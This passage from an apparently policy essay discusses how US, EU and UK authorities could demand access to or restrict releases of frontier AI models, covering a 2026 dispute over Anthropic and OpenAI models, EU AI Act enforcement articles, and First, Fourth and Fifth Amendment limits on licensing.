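- how easily someone could find it.

An agreed scale would have made the June dispute easier to resolve. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first item, and officials who disagreed could have explained why. But a scale drafted by the companies might set the threshold for government action too high. Regulators should choose the threshold themselves and publish it before they next need it.

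### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners. Officials had to approve access case by case, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business news service Yicai. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the models' users.

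Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI apparently received a request, not an order. None of these accounts identifies a legal power officials could have used to enforce the request, or describes the test results behind it. The accounts therefore don't show whether officials thought GPT-5.6 had crossed a particular threshold or simply wanted to treat it like Mythos 5.

OpenAI may have felt it had little choice after what had just happened to its competitor. In the Yicai article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the administration's approach a system of "soft compliance". In her view, companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model poses a security risk. The approach can produce quick decisions without a new law, but a company that objects has no formal decision to appeal, and the public has no published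 reasons to examine.

In late September the White House moved towards letting companies check themselves. Executives from six companies signed a one-page accord that commits them to internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the external auditors by the end of the year. They also aim to have independent committees of their boards review compliance by 31 January 2027. Because the companies will hire their own auditors, the accord has the same conflict of interest as the auditing rules in Illinois, but unlike those rules it has no penalties.

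### The EU's power to demand access

The European Commission has clearer powers than any US agency described here. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide the model's technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. It can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can request access through an API, the software connection that customers use, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

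The article doesn't mention weights. A lawyer for the Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" includes a copy of them, but the developer could reply that a copy isn't appropriate. A demand for the weights would be hard to justify if the Commission could answer its question with a fine-tuning interface or a visit to the developer's offices. The text is consistent with starting with limited access and asking for more only when necessary. It leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including how the Commission chooses experts, to separate implementing rules.

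Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its obligations, withholding information or failing to provide access. If Tarn had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Fines should deter refusal better than lying, because the Commission will always know whether it got access but may never learn about a test that Tarn concealed.

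The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, and can fine one that doesn't comply. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to put a model on the market, and the Commission has to consult a board of member states' representatives before it begins an evaluation. The process seems better suited to investigating a model over several months than to deciding within a week whether customers may have it.

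These powers weren't much use when European officials wanted access to Mythos in the spring of 2026. The Commission couldn't impose fines under Article 101 until 2 August. According to The Next Web, the EU was demanding access to use the model for its own cyber defence, while the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more organisations. Article 92 wouldn't have settled that dispute even if it had been fully in force, because it lets the Commission evaluate a model but doesn't give European institutions a right to use it as a security tool. A developer that hadn't yet put a model on the EU market could also argue that the Act's duties didn't apply to it.

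Foreign regulators may also need an agreement with Washington, as well as the power to make demands of the company. Between 12 and 26 June, Anthropic needed a US licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model. If the Commission had asked for access then, Anthropic might have had to break either American export rules or, once the fines were available, European law. Transferring the weights would have been a more serious problem, because the US government could not have taken the copy back.

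### Testing by agreement in Britain

The UK has an experienced testing body, AISI, but no comparable legal powers. AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it can't block a release. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch but had no say in whether the launch went ahead.

British officials can still influence a developer by telling it about a weakness before release or by publishing an unflattering result afterwards. AISI's findings may also persuade a government that does have the power to act. But the June letter could have interrupted AISI's access to the Anthropic models even if the company wanted to continue, because most of AISI's testers are presumably foreign nationals under American law. Sources told Axios in August that it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the White House framework.

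### Constitutional limits on an American licence

Congress could replace these informal American arrangements with a law that requires approval before release. Developers would probably challenge it in court, and the outcome could depend partly on what the law required them to hand over.

Their main argument would come from the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraints*, which stop people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician challenged export rules that required a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but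 the government relaxed its rules and the larger panel never decided it.

A developer that wanted to publish its weights could compare them to Bernstein's code. The comparison isn't very close, because programmers write and read source code to explain ideas to each other, while nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what the developer thinks. The panel also limited its ruling to source code. The government could reply that it was regulating what the model does, such as breaking into computers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted a similar distinction when it upheld restrictions on software that unlocked DVDs. A company that only sells access to a model would have to argue that the service itself is speech, perhaps because the model produces text.

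If a court treated a release as speech, the approval process would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system because it lacked adequate safeguards. The Court said a censor must quickly either issue a licence or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. A licensing law for AI would be easier to defend if it had written thresholds, a fixed deadline and prompt review by a judge. The action against Fable 5 had no published threshold. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

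Two other parts of the Constitution apply more directly to the weights. One is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts official searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that hotels must have a chance to challenge a demand for their guest records before they face a penalty. A developer would want the same chance before it had to hand over anything. However, courts allow more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, and Congress might try to make AI one of them.

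The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company's trade secrets were property, but that the government could require the company to submit data as a condition of selling its products if the company knew the terms in advance. However, the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. By the same reasoning, a law could probably require a developer to submit its weights for confidential testing, but the government could owe an enormous sum if officials broke a promise of confidentiality.

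These cases give a regulator some reason to ask for less than the weights. Asking for test results, a remote connection or an on-site inspection takes less of the developer's property and is easier to justify as no broader than necessary. A narrower request wouldn't answer the objection about prior restraint, because that concerns the government's power to stop a release. A company barred from publishing its model could raise it whether officials had tested a copy on their own machines or through the company's servers.
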